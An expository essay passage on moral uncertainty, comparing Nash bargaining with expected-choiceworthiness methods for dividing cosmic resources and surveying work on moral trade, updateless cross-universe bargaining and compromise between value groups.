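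Only the saturating theory gets a tiny share of the stars, and that share hardly depends on the planner's credence in the theory. Reducing the credence from 50% to 1% lowers the share only from 2.3 × 10^-9 to 1.8 × 10^-9, because credence appears inside the logarithm. At 1% credence, a square-root theory would get 0.5% of the stars and a linear one would get 1%.

The next table extends to much lower credences. For comparison, it includes MEC with each theory rescaled so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, which corresponds to the exchange rate K = 1.

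| Credence in the saturating theory | Stars under Nash | Its score | Stars under MEC | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230 billion | almost 100% | 230 billion | almost 100% |
| 1% | 184 billion | almost 100% | 184 billion | almost 100% |
| 10^-6 | 92 billion | 99.99% | 92 billion | 99.99% |
| 10^-9 | 24 billion | 91% | 23 billion | 90% |
| 10^-10 | 7 billion | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 10^-12 | 100 million | 1% | 0 | 0% |

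The two methods agree so closely because both theories can score almost 1 at once. Near 1, the logarithm is almost a straight line, so summing the logarithms of the scores gives nearly the same ranking as summing the scores. The methods differ when one theory might get almost nothing. The logarithm of a gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero, so a Nash bargain with this disagreement point always gives every theory something. MEC gives the saturating theory nothing once the planner's credence in it falls to about 10^-10.

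### Where the bargaining starts

Bargains between moral theories are imaginary, so no fact settles what would happen if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose to choose whichever disagreement point gives the most satisfactory results overall, and they consider several:

- **The worst outcome.** Each theory starts from its lowest score among the available options. This "anti-utopia point" need not be something that could actually happen, since the worst outcomes for different theories may be incompatible.
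- **The random dictator.** A lottery gives each theory a chance of deciding everything, equal to the planner's credence in it.
- **An outside default.** The planner might do nothing, for example, or do whatever is best apart from moral considerations.

For the stars, it makes little difference whether the bargaining starts from the worst outcome or the random dictator. With equal credences, the second theory would receive these shares:

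| Second theory | Nash, worst outcome | Nash, random dictator | MEC, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 2.3 × 10^-9 | 2.3 × 10^-9 | 2.3 × 10^-9 |
| Logarithmic | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Square root | 33% | 37% | 25% |
| Linear | 50% | 50% | any share |

An outside default can matter much more. Suppose the default is that the planner does nothing. The Earth then survives and the other stars stay empty, so the Earth theory scores 1 and the happiness theory scores 0. No bargain may leave the Earth theory worse off than it is under the default, so the planner has to spare the Sun even if its credence in the Earth theory is one in 10^30. If the default is instead that every star goes to happiness, the happiness theory has nothing to gain from an agreement, and the Earth theory gets nothing however plausible it is.

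If the default is terrible for one theory, bargaining can also give control to a very unlikely one, which brings back a form of fanaticism. Suppose a planner has 99% credence in one linear theory and 1% in another. On a scale where receiving no stars scores 0 and receiving all of them scores 1, failure to agree would score −1,000 for the first theory and 0 for the second. Any agreement improves the first theory's score by at least 1,000, so the number of stars it receives barely changes the logarithm of its gain. The planner therefore maximises the Nash product by giving every star to the second theory.

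Starting from the worst available outcome avoids this, but then the planner has to decide which options count as available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient animals do. He receives four applications:

| Application | Value if all sentient animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
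| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are never better than the other proposals on either theory, so they should not affect the decision. Yet including them can change which of the other proposals the Nash rule selects. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories. Without the rat experiments, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and the rule selects eradicating the disease, which gains 5 and 9 over them. Including the rat experiments lowers the worst score on the first theory to −50. Eradicating the disease then gains 65 and 9, a product of 585, while cash gains 60 and 10, a product of 600, so Abdullah would switch to cash.

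The remedy is to take the worst scores only from options that no alternative beats on one theory without doing worse on another. MEC with equal ranges needs the same remedy, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the two approaches as roughly equal on this point.

### Splitting, coin tosses and Independence

With two linear theories, the Nash rule divides resources in proportion to credence if bargaining starts from the worst outcome. The donor with 60% credence in deworming and 40% in soup kitchens would split her money 60–40, instead of giving everything to deworming as MEC recommends. Many people in her position feel strongly drawn to splitting their money, and the Nash rule can justify this without assuming that either cause has diminishing returns.

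However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash rule justifies tossing a suitably weighted coin for all the money just as well as it justifies splitting it. If both theories are linear, each assigns the same value to a 60% chance of giving everything to deworming as to giving deworming 60% of the money for certain. The Nash rule depends only on these expected scores, so it ranks the two options equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

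The Nash rule is averse to risk about which moral theory is correct, but not to risk about what will happen. In another of their examples, the planner has equal credence in two theories and chooses between two acts. The first act depends on a fair coin: it scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. The second act always scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. MEC ranks the acts equally, since each averages 1.5. The first act's expected score is 1.5 on both theories, so with a disagreement point of zero its weighted product is 1.5, compared with 1.41 for the second act, and the Nash rule ranks it higher. The ranking would be the same if the coin decided between a wonderful outcome and a dreadful one by every theory's standards, as long as the expected scores were the same.

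One possible defence of the coin is that it would be harmless if everybody used it. If a million donors tossed coins weighted 60–40, about 60% of their money would go to deworming, just as if each had split it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this solves a coordination problem between donors, which is separate from the question of what one uncertain person should do. The defence also fails for a single planner who controls all the stars and can divide them only once.

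Randomising also weakens the earlier case for compromise. In Newberry and Ord's example, the compromise scored 0.5 on both theories, but a fair coin toss between the two extreme options has an expected score of 0.55 on each. If the coin toss is available and the theories have equal credence, the Nash rule ranks it above the compromise.

This preference for mixtures violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if L is at least as good as M, then a gamble between L and any third option N is at least as good as the same gamble between M and N. Suppose again that two linear theories have equal credence. Giving all the stars to either theory leaves the other with a gain of zero, so both options have a product of zero and are equally good. Independence then implies that replacing one with the other in a gamble makes no difference. But a fair coin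 toss between the two options gives each theory an expected gain of 0.5, so the product is above zero, while a toss that gives the stars to the same theory either way still has a product of zero.

Nash bargaining violates Independence, which every version of MEC satisfies, so it is not just MEC with unusual units. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't consider this an objection in itself, since any real alternative to MEC must violate at least one of the axioms.

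The choice between Nash bargaining and maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) with equal ranges matters little when a saturating theory bargains with a linear one. A fair coin toss for all the stars is worth 0.5 to each theory, while the Nash division is worth almost 1 to both, so Nash bargaining clearly selects the guaranteed division over the coin toss. The choice of method matters far more when each theory needs most of the universe to achieve most of its value.

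### Two verdicts

In their 2019 working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, because the bargaining rule is indifferent to coin tosses and its recommendations depend on how many decisions the planner considers together. They thought the best case for bargaining was its greater resistance to fanaticism, though they were unsure whether that was an advantage.

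The 2024 version in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* is more favourable to bargaining. In it, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open which approach is better. They write, in a passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, that bargaining is "not obviously superior" to MEC but not "clearly inferior" either.

### Owning first, then trading

A rival approach gives each theory resources instead of bargaining power. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines dividing a person into sub-agents, each fully committed to one moral theory. Each sub-agent receives a share of the person's money and time equal to the person's credence in its theory. The sub-agents can use their shares separately or make deals with each other. For example, someone with 10% credence in the view that people should give away most of what they have would give roughly 10% to charity, or slightly more.

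In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd develops this into an economic model. He compares moral uncertainty to scarcity, which societies can address by assigning property rights and letting people trade. Like Plant, he wants to justify giving 60% of a donor's money to the cause favoured by a theory with 60% credence.

Lloyd objects that the Nash rule often fails to produce this result. Suppose that the theory with 60% credence values its share of the money at the square root of that share, while the other theory values its share linearly. The Nash rule then gives the first theory only about half of the money when bargaining starts from the random dictator, and 43% when it starts from the worst outcome. The first theory does badly because it is risk-averse. It values a guaranteed 36% of the money as much as a 60% chance of all of it, since √0.36 = 0.6, so it would accept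 a poor deal to avoid the lottery. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

The objection affects how the stars are divided because a theory's utility function can level off from caution about risk as well as from satiation. The extremely cautious total utilitarian described earlier ranks all certain outcomes as an ordinary total utilitarian does, but the Nash rule would treat the cautious theory as satiable. It might give that theory a few hundred billion stars, when it would have given the ordinary version half the universe. MEC has the same problem if it measures choiceworthiness by how a theory ranks gambles.

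The Nash rule cannot handle theories that don't rank gambles by expected value, so Lloyd uses a different rule for them, which he calls Position Maximin. It applies only to deals that every theory finds at least as good as no deal and that can't be improved for one theory without making another worse off. Each deal gets a score from each theory, equal to the fraction of these deals that the theory ranks no higher than that one. The rule selects the deal whose lowest score is largest. Suppose three theories rank three deals, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; as Z, Y, X; and as Y, X, Z. The rule selects Y, the only deal that no theory ranks last.

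Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Plant and Lloyd, use the Nash rule in "Moral Marketplace Theory" but change the disagreement point. If the theories make no deal, each controls its own share. They also omit the exponents, because credence already determines the size of each theory's share.

One example of such a trade involves a donor with equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Spending the whole budget on fertility treatment scores 10 under total utilitarianism and −10 under anti-natalism, and spending it on contraception scores the reverse. Spending it on bed nets against malaria scores 3 under both. Without a deal, half the budget goes to the cause each theory ranks highest, the effects cancel out, and both theories score 0. Under the Nash solution, the whole budget goes to bed nets and both score 3.

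The deal changes when the theories own unequal shares of the resources. Plant notes that a theory with £1,000 might prefer to ignore an opponent with £1 rather than compromise. In the fertility example, credences of 70% and 30% would give the utilitarian theory a score of 4 without a deal, so it would reject spending everything on bed nets. The formula then gives a split of about 34% for fertility and 66% for bed nets.

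### A satiable theory that owns too much

Suppose a planner has 30% credence in the saturating theory and 70% in the linear one. The table shows the result of applying the Nash rule from three starting points.

| Disagreement point | Saturating theory's share | Linear theory's score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 2.2 × 10^-9 | almost 100% |
| Random dictator | 2.1 × 10^-9 | almost 100% |
| Proportional ownership | 30% | 70% |

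Under proportional ownership, the saturating theory starts with 3 × 10^19 stars, about 650 million times as many as it needs to score 99%. It could keep a trillion stars and give the rest to the linear theory, losing less than 10^-43 of its value. But a deal must not make either theory worse off, and the linear theory has nothing to offer to make up for even that tiny loss. So no trade happens, and the linear theory gets 30% less than it could have.

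The random dictator gives a very different result with the same credences, because it leaves the saturating theory with a 70% risk of getting nothing. A small certain share is then a great improvement for that theory. It would face no such risk if it were already guaranteed 30% of the stars.

The saturating function never becomes completely flat, but a theory that had no use for more stars would be indifferent between keeping its surplus and giving it away. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George could buy his dream car or donate the money to save a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense theory that permits either choice, but has some credence in a theory that requires the donation. They consider it appropriate for George to give either everything or only the demanding theory's share. By the same reasoning, a planner could appropriately leave the linear theory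 with either 70% of the stars or almost all of them.

Trade works better when the satiable theory wants something in particular. For things that cannot be divided, Lloyd gives each theory a lottery ticket for each item, with a chance of winning equal to the planner's credence in that theory. An Earth theory with 30% credence would have a 30% chance of winning the Sun and a 30% chance of winning each other star. It would trade all its tickets for the other stars for the linear theory's ticket for the Sun. The Earth would then be safe for certain, and the linear theory would have every star except the Sun. The theories reach this agreement, which is the one described at the start, because each holds tickets that the other values more.

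When there is nothing to exchange, a higher credence in the satiable theory makes the waste worse. A planner with 99% credence in it would give it 99% of the universe and the linear theory 1%, though nearly all of the satiable theory's share would add almost nothing by its own standards. With the worst outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash rule would give the satiable theory 2.8 × 10^-9 of the stars and the linear theory the rest. Lloyd remarks that a donor with unlimited money could give two charities more than either could use, so uncertainty between them would not be a problem. Vast resources come close to this for a satiable theory, but under a linear theory the loss of any star still reduces value.

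### Is proportional ownership justified?

The approach assumes that a theory with 30% credence is entitled to 30% of the resources. Critics can object that a theory of moral uncertainty ought to derive such a conclusion rather than assume it. It is not obvious that credence should entitle a theory to resources, especially resources it has no use for.

Kaczmarek and colleagues rely mainly on the intuition that donors who are unsure between two causes should support both in proportion to their credence in each. They note that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to follow a similar principle. This shows that some people find the principle attractive, but donors can diversify for other reasons, such as diminishing returns within each cause.

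Lloyd mentions a reason to distrust the intuition for splitting donations under moral uncertainty. Many investors spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered. They often put four-fifths of their money into bonds when offered four bond funds and one share fund, and four-fifths into shares when offered four share funds and one bond fund. Splitting donations could be a similar habit. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty holds up much better on reflection than any intuition he has for splitting under factual uncertainty.

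The Nash rule's exponents also need a justification, and Lloyd thinks the choice to include them is undermotivated. One argument for them is that if 60 delegates for one theory and 40 for another bargain with equal power in the parliament, the product of all their gains is g_1^60 × g_2^40, which is largest for the same option as g_1^0.6 × g_2^0.4.

Dropping the exponents also creates a problem for the marketplace, because its recommendation then depends on how the planner counts theories. In the fertility example with credences of 70% and 30%, suppose the planner counts the utilitarian theory as two identical theories with credences of 35% each. Together they own what the single theory owned, but their gain now appears twice in the product. The recommended spending on fertility rises from 34% to 41%, although the planner's moral beliefs have not changed.

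## What the bargain covers, and when it is struck

So far the planner has divided all the stars in a single decision. A planner could also decide about each star separately, or about the stars together with everything else in life, and the Nash rule can give a different answer in each case.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two others die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours giving to reduce extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless.

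| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund work on extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund work on extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies the Nash rule to each choice separately, she tosses a fair coin both times. The rule ignores the scale of a theory's scores, so in a choice between only two options it also ignores how much each theory has at stake. On average, the two coin tosses score 0 on both theories.

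If Jenny makes the choices together, she can let the two people die and fund the work on extinction, which scores 9 on both theories. She then follows each theory on the choice where its stakes are highest. Measured from −10, the lowest score that either theory gives to a serious option, this combination gains 19 on both theories, while the coin tosses gain only 10. The Nash rule selects the combination for any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%. If she had 90% credence in utilitarianism and made the choices separately, the rule would give her a 90% chance of killing someone.

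Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence as a defect. Since nobody can settle a whole life's choices at once, a usable theory must let people consider a few decisions at a time and still reach roughly the same conclusions. There is also no single correct way to divide a life into decisions, so the conclusions should be similar across many different divisions. They call this requirement small-world consistency.

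They argue that MEC meets it, provided that each theory values the two issues independently. With the scores in the table, sparing the one person lowers utilitarianism's score by 1 point and raises the common-sense theory's by 19, whatever Jenny does with the money. But this works only if she uses the same exchange rate throughout. If she rescaled the theories for each choice, so that each theory's better option scored 1 and its worse one 0, both choices would be ties, and MEC would depend on bundling too.

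Small shares of the stars also depend on bundling the decisions into one bargain. With equal credence in the linear and saturating theories, the Nash rule gave the saturating theory 230 billion stars. If the planner instead decided about each of the 10^20 stars separately, the rule would toss a coin for each one, and the saturating theory would get about half the universe, far more than it can use. The Earth theory, with 40% credence, would be certain to save the Sun in a bargain over all the stars, but would have only a 40% chance of saving it in a decision about the Sun alone.

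Larger bundles are difficult too, because a bargain that covers a whole life has to allow for changes of mind. Jenny might become 90% confident in utilitarianism next year. The delegates could agree on a plan that covers every way her credences might change, but that would be even harder to work out.

### Trading influence between possible universes

In 2014 the computer engineer Wei Dai took bundling much further, with an argument in which delegates bargain over universes of different sizes. People used to think that the universe might support unlimited computation, whereas Dai's best guess was that it could support only about 10^120 more operations before life became impossible. (The physics paper *Computational capacity of the universe* arrives at a similar number, but for the operations that the universe could have performed since it began.)

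Dai imagines Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3, which is a power tower of more than seven trillion threes. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is vast. On average, Eve gains $450,000 and Tom loses the same amount, but he is happy with the deal because money could do so much more good in the vast universe.

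The argument then moves from two people to one:

1. A morally uncertain person has a moral parliament in which some delegates resemble Tom and others resemble Eve.
2. Before learning the size of the universe, Tom's delegates would have sold their votes in small universes for votes in vast ones.
3. The evidence now suggests that our universe is small by this measure.
4. Eve's delegates should therefore control the parliament, and the person should care little about wasting the resources of our universe, however large they seem.

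In a simpler example, the universe is equally likely to have 10^20 or 10^30 stars. A planner has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a family theory, which says the planner should devote all their effort to their own family. Each 1% of effort spent on utilitarian ends fills 1% of the stars with happy people. The family theory values each 1% of effort the same whichever size the universe is.

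| | Utilitarian share of effort, small universe | Utilitarian share of effort, large universe | Expected stars filled | Family theory's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50% | 50% | 2.5 × 10^29 | 0.5 |
| Trade | 0% | 75% | 3.75 × 10^29 | 0.625 |

Both theories gain from this trade, which is the Nash solution if bargaining starts from equal shares in both universes. If the planner then learns that the universe has 10^20 stars, none of the effort goes to filling them under the trade, although the planner still has 50% credence in total utilitarianism.

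Even if the utilitarian delegates valued the large universe only twice as much as the small one, the Nash rule would have them give up the small one completely in return for 87.5% of the effort in the large one. A ceiling on value would prevent the trade only if the small universe were already big enough to reach that ceiling.

However, the trade requires a partner that can use everything in the small universe. The family theory can absorb all of the planner's effort, but a satiable theory gains little from more stars. If the utilitarian delegates bargained with the saturating theory over both universes, with each side starting from nothing, the saturating theory would get about 450 billion stars in whichever universe turned out to be real. That is twice what it gets when they bargain over the small universe alone, but still less than one part in 10^8 of that universe. Dai's argument therefore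 threatens today's efforts to secure the far future more than it threatens a linear theory's share of the stars when its rivals are satiable.

### Does the trade bind anyone?

Nobody made the trade before learning how large the universe is. Dai bases the case for honouring it anyway on updateless decision theory, which recommends following whichever plan would have looked best before the evidence came in. By similar reasoning, a person who would have accepted a favourable bet should pay after losing, even if nobody offered the bet beforehand. Dai is not sure this is right, because the conclusion is counterintuitive, the decision theory may be wrong, and nobody knows exactly what it implies for humans.

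One reader replied that people could not keep the other side of the bargain. If the universe had been vast, Tom's delegates would have been entitled to demand huge sacrifices, but people who give up too much of their quality of life work badly for years. If a person could not have made those sacrifices, their delegates have no claim to anything in return when the universe is small.

The same reader argued that ordinary reasoning already gives people a reason to change their spending, without any past deal. A philanthropist who splits a budget evenly between present needs and the far future should give more to the far future after learning that the universe is vast, because the money can achieve more there, and more to present needs after learning that it is small. But this reply assumes that the philanthropist has an exchange rate between the value of the two causes, which bargaining was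 supposed to make unnecessary.

Dai points out that forbidding such trades also has a drawback, since a person may then choose an option that every one of their theories ranks below another available option, as Jenny does when she tosses two coins. In richard_ngo's online thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (2019), Dai calls this a central open problem for the parliament and for moral uncertainty in general. Another participant suggests giving all the delegates the same discount rate, so that they care equally about the future, but suspects that similar problems would come up in other forms. The example with two universes supports that suspicion, since its theories disagree about the importance of size, not time.

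### Which universes were possible?

The trade also depends on how likely the planner thought each size was, but only weakly. If the planner had given the large universe only a one-in-a-million chance, it would still have accounted for 10^24 expected stars, against 10^20 for the small one. The utilitarian delegates would have given up the small universe for full control of the large one, leaving the family theory with a 99.9999% chance of receiving all the planner's effort. They would lose by this trade only if the chance of the large universe were below about one in 10^10.

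It is harder to say which evidence the planner should set aside. Dai starts from what people believed some years ago, but an updateless planner might start from before there was any evidence about physics, and there is no agreed way to assign probabilities from there. The size of the universe may also still be an open question. One reader thought the universe was almost certainly infinite, because most observers would live in infinite universes. Another replied that the accelerating expansion of space leaves only a finite part within reach. While that is uncertain, delegates could still make the trade in advance, and the planner would not have to honour a purely hypothetical deal.

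The trade fails if there is no limit to how large the universe might be. Suppose the universe has 4 stars with probability 1/2, 16 with probability 1/4, 64 with probability 1/8, and so on. These possibilities contribute 2, 4, 8 and so on expected stars, so the total is infinite. If the utilitarian delegates give up all influence in the four-star universe, they lose a finite amount from an infinite total, so their expected value stays the same, while the family theory gains. The same is true of each larger universe. By repeating this step, the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence in every possible universe.

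Beckstead and Thomas discuss related problems with unbounded payoffs, which philosophers associate with the St Petersburg gamble, a game with an infinite expected payout. With such payoffs, the expected value may even be undefined. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence about humanity's future supports a probability distribution with an undefined expected value, and proposes an extension of expected value theory to deal with it. Without some such extension, the utilitarian delegates could not work out what to accept in exchange for their votes.

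### Value in other universes

Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the 2014 argument, and looks for ways people in a small universe could affect larger ones. For example, our universe might be a simulation running on a computer in a much richer universe. Our descendants might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might release them out of kindness or a wish for company.

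If any of this is possible, influence in our universe could be worth far more to Tom's delegates than its stars are, and they should have asked for more in exchange for it. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* does not recommend attempting an escape now, because Dai thinks a mistake in the reasoning could waste an enormous amount of value. He wants civilisation to become better at philosophy first, partly with the help of advanced AI.

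*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) also relies on satisfying some values across many universes using very few resources. It describes a fallback for AI designers who cannot specify human values well enough. They could give their AI a "porous" value, which concerns a huge volume of space but leaves nearly all of it free for other uses. For example, the AI might want distant civilisations' AIs each to build a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. It could not build these files itself, so it would offer those AIs influence over its own actions in return. The parties could never communicate, so each would have to act on a prediction of what the other would do.

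In Bostrom's example, the designers fail, and their AI's goal is to fill 10^11 galaxies with paperclips. If every distant AI built a cookie, the outcome would be 10% better by the paperclip AI's standards, so persuading 1% of them to build one is worth 0.1% of its galaxies, or 10^8. (Bostrom's figure is 10^9, which does not follow from his formula.) Suppose that the distant AIs capture 1% of the gains from this trade, that 1% of them have any concern for humans, and that this concern carries 1% of the weight in their decisions. Humans would still get 100 galaxies. If these were the size of the Milky Way, they would contain over 400 times as many stars as the saturating value needs to score 99%.

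The AI's utility function would need careful design. If its utility were the fraction of all regions of space that contained a cookie, and only one region in 10^200 had an AI to build one, no trade could noticeably change it. The example avoids this problem by using the fraction of distant AIs that build a cookie. But the proposal still depends on cooperation between parties who never meet, and nobody knows whether such cooperation would work.

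### Bargaining before and after people are rich

Within a single universe, people may bargain before they know how rich they will become. Forethought points out that Nash bargaining could give very different results now than later. Today, people with both satiable and linear wants might get most of what they want from goods whose value levels off quickly. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and only their linear wants are left to bargain over.

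The difference can be large for the person who gave 99 points to comfort, family and home, and up to one point to owning the universe. Suppose this person bargains with the happiness party at equal weights, and each side has an even chance of winning everything if they fail to agree. While the person's home is at stake, that contest is worth an expected 50 points to them. The Nash solution secures their home and leaves practically all the stars to the happiness party, which gives the person 99 points.

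If they bargain after the home is safe, only the stars are at stake. The contest is then worth 99.5 points to the person, who will accept nothing less than half the universe. By waiting, the person gains half a point, and the happiness party loses half of what it could have had.

People will settle for little in an early bargain because they have so much to lose. If the contest might come before their home is safe, waiting is better only for someone who is about 99% sure of reaching safety in time. Even fairly confident people would therefore have reason to settle early, provided that they know what they want. Those who later find they want the stars more than they thought may regret the agreement, and once their homes are safe they have little to lose by trying to reopen it.

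## Trade between groups with different values

Groups of people who disagree can make real agreements, unlike the imaginary delegates of moral theories. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) explains how people with conflicting moral views can make deals that each of them thinks improve the world. Its examples come from everyday life, but much of the reasoning carries over to groups that want to use the stars in different ways.

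### Moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Victoria gives only about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian for as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul puts up with a small inconvenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to poor people. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

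The definition excludes some deals that both sides consider good for the world. Two charities might swap a car for a redesigned website because they need different things, and they could do so even if their moral views were identical.

People with directly opposed views can also trade if they agree about something else. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Both also think well of the charity Oxfam. If their donations would cancel each other out, both should prefer to give their combined $2,000 to Oxfam.

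The deal can still work when the donors disagree considerably. Suppose each donor thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then believes that the two campaign donations together would help their own side as much as a single $500 donation to it. They should still agree to the deal if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign, since a quarter of $2,000 is $500. Their planned donations don't have to be equal either. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 and give the other $9,000 to his campaign.

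Parties can trade even over a value they share, if one of them cares about it more. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025), a draft paper that builds on Ord's account, gives the example of a 1987 deal between Bolivia and the charity Conservation International. The charity bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Countries have since made more than 140 deals of this kind.

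For real parties, the disagreement point is what would happen without a deal, and each party can refuse any offer it considers worse than that. Sometimes every simple offer is worse than no deal for at least one party. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday on separate good causes. They would achieve more together, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. They could toss a coin to choose a project, or the person whose project is chosen could redirect some donations to a charity the other prefers. Ord thinks the second method will usually give both of them more.

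A moral trade improves the world only by the standards of the people who make it. Others may think it makes the world worse. If the trade divides up the stars, those others could include everyone who had no power when it was made.

### Taking part under different moral theories

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, usually have no objection to moral trade, because they care that good is done, not who does it. However, Ord points out that they can be difficult partners, because most forms of consequentialism require a person to break a deal once the other side has done its part, if keeping it would do less good and there is no enforcement or reputation at stake.

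Deontologists can't agree to do anything they consider forbidden, but none of these trades requires that. A deontologist might think avoiding meat is much more important than persuading others to avoid it, but one who objects to meat because animals suffer still has some reason to want other people to stop eating it. Another worry is that a donation may have little moral worth if the donor gives only because of a deal. Ord replies that societies often give people nonmoral reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder, and few deontologists object. A deontologist who never lies or breaks a promise is also an unusually reliable trading partner.

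Virtue ethicists, who base ethics on good character, may doubt that it is compassionate to pay someone else to give up meat. Ord replies by drawing on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they begin for the wrong reasons. Paul might become more compassionate by eating as a compassionate person would.

### Two kinds of trust

Victoria needs to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. A model from Pelc's paper illustrates why she might worry. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their own party or to a charity for public parks. Each values a dollar for their own party at γ, counts a dollar for the other party as a loss of γ, and values a dollar for the parks at α. The table gives the result for one of the donors.

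| | Opponent gives to the parks | Opponent gives to their party |
|---|---|---|
| Donor gives to the parks | 200α | 100α − 100γ |
| Donor gives to their party | 100α + 100γ | 0 |

If both donors keep the deal, each gains 200α compared with no deal. But if γ is larger than α, as it presumably is for someone who was going to give to a party, each donor does better by cheating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both are worse off if both cheat than if both keep the deal.

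People can reduce the temptation to cheat in the same ways as in ordinary trade. They can show each other receipts and end the deal if one cheats, so both have a reason to keep it going. They can also each leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if they break the deal.

Victoria also needs to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks it is much harder to secure. Receipts can't prove what Paul would have done without the deal, and Paul himself may not know what he would have chosen in five years' time. Ord expects the problem to be smallest in short deals between friends, or between people with a reputation for honesty. It seldom arises in ordinary purchases, because the seller wouldn't have given the goods away.

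Kaufman (2014) notes in *Counterfactual Trust* that when the problem does arise in ordinary trade, it usually involves extortion. Suppose a neighbour offers to take payment for not building an extra storey that would block your view of the sea. You can't tell whether the neighbour wanted the storey or only the money. Similarly, if many people were willing to pay others to become vegetarians, some might eat meat just so they could sell a promise to stop.

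Ord accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. He doubts that they would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they did. But an offer may be worthwhile for an individual buyer even if it encourages bad behaviour in general, so the offers might continue. In a division of the stars, a group could claim to want galaxies it has no use for, so that it could sell them.

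### Would people agree?

Some people have already made trades of this kind. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes. For example, a supporter of Al Gore in a state that Gore was sure to win or lose could vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a closely contested state voted for Gore. This gave Gore a vote where it might matter without reducing Nader's national total. Thousands of people used these sites, although they couldn't check how their partners had voted.

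Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's. About 86% would cancel a $100 donation to a political party against an opponent's, and 73% would do the same with donations for and against abortion rights. Pelc then tried to make the deal less appealing by surveying 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and 83% still agreed. Strong partisans agreed less often (78%) than moderates (88%).

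In the first survey, the most common reservation was that the other person might not keep the deal. About a quarter chose it, compared with roughly 15% who thought people should not make deals over moral or political beliefs. In the second survey, it made almost no difference whether the opponent was moderate or strongly committed. Pelc had expected a committed opponent to make the deal more attractive, but in the model above the deal is worth 200α to each side however strongly either feels.

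The donations in both surveys were imaginary, so the results may be weak evidence of what people would do with their own money. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to match real donations to the two main US parties and cancel them against each other, but it failed. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the legal questions and that the site closed before it matched anyone. According to Pelc, the commission eventually approved the idea, but the founder lacked the estimated $2 million needed to run it.

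### When compromise beats a contest

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) considers larger stakes. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if most wild habitats disappear. In his example, each side has a 50% chance of taking full control of the future. If winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth 0, the contest has an expected value of 50 for each.

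The welfarists might instead propose to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would also preserve some members of every species. Tomasik supposes that each side would consider this about 60% as good as total victory, so both gain ten percentage points.

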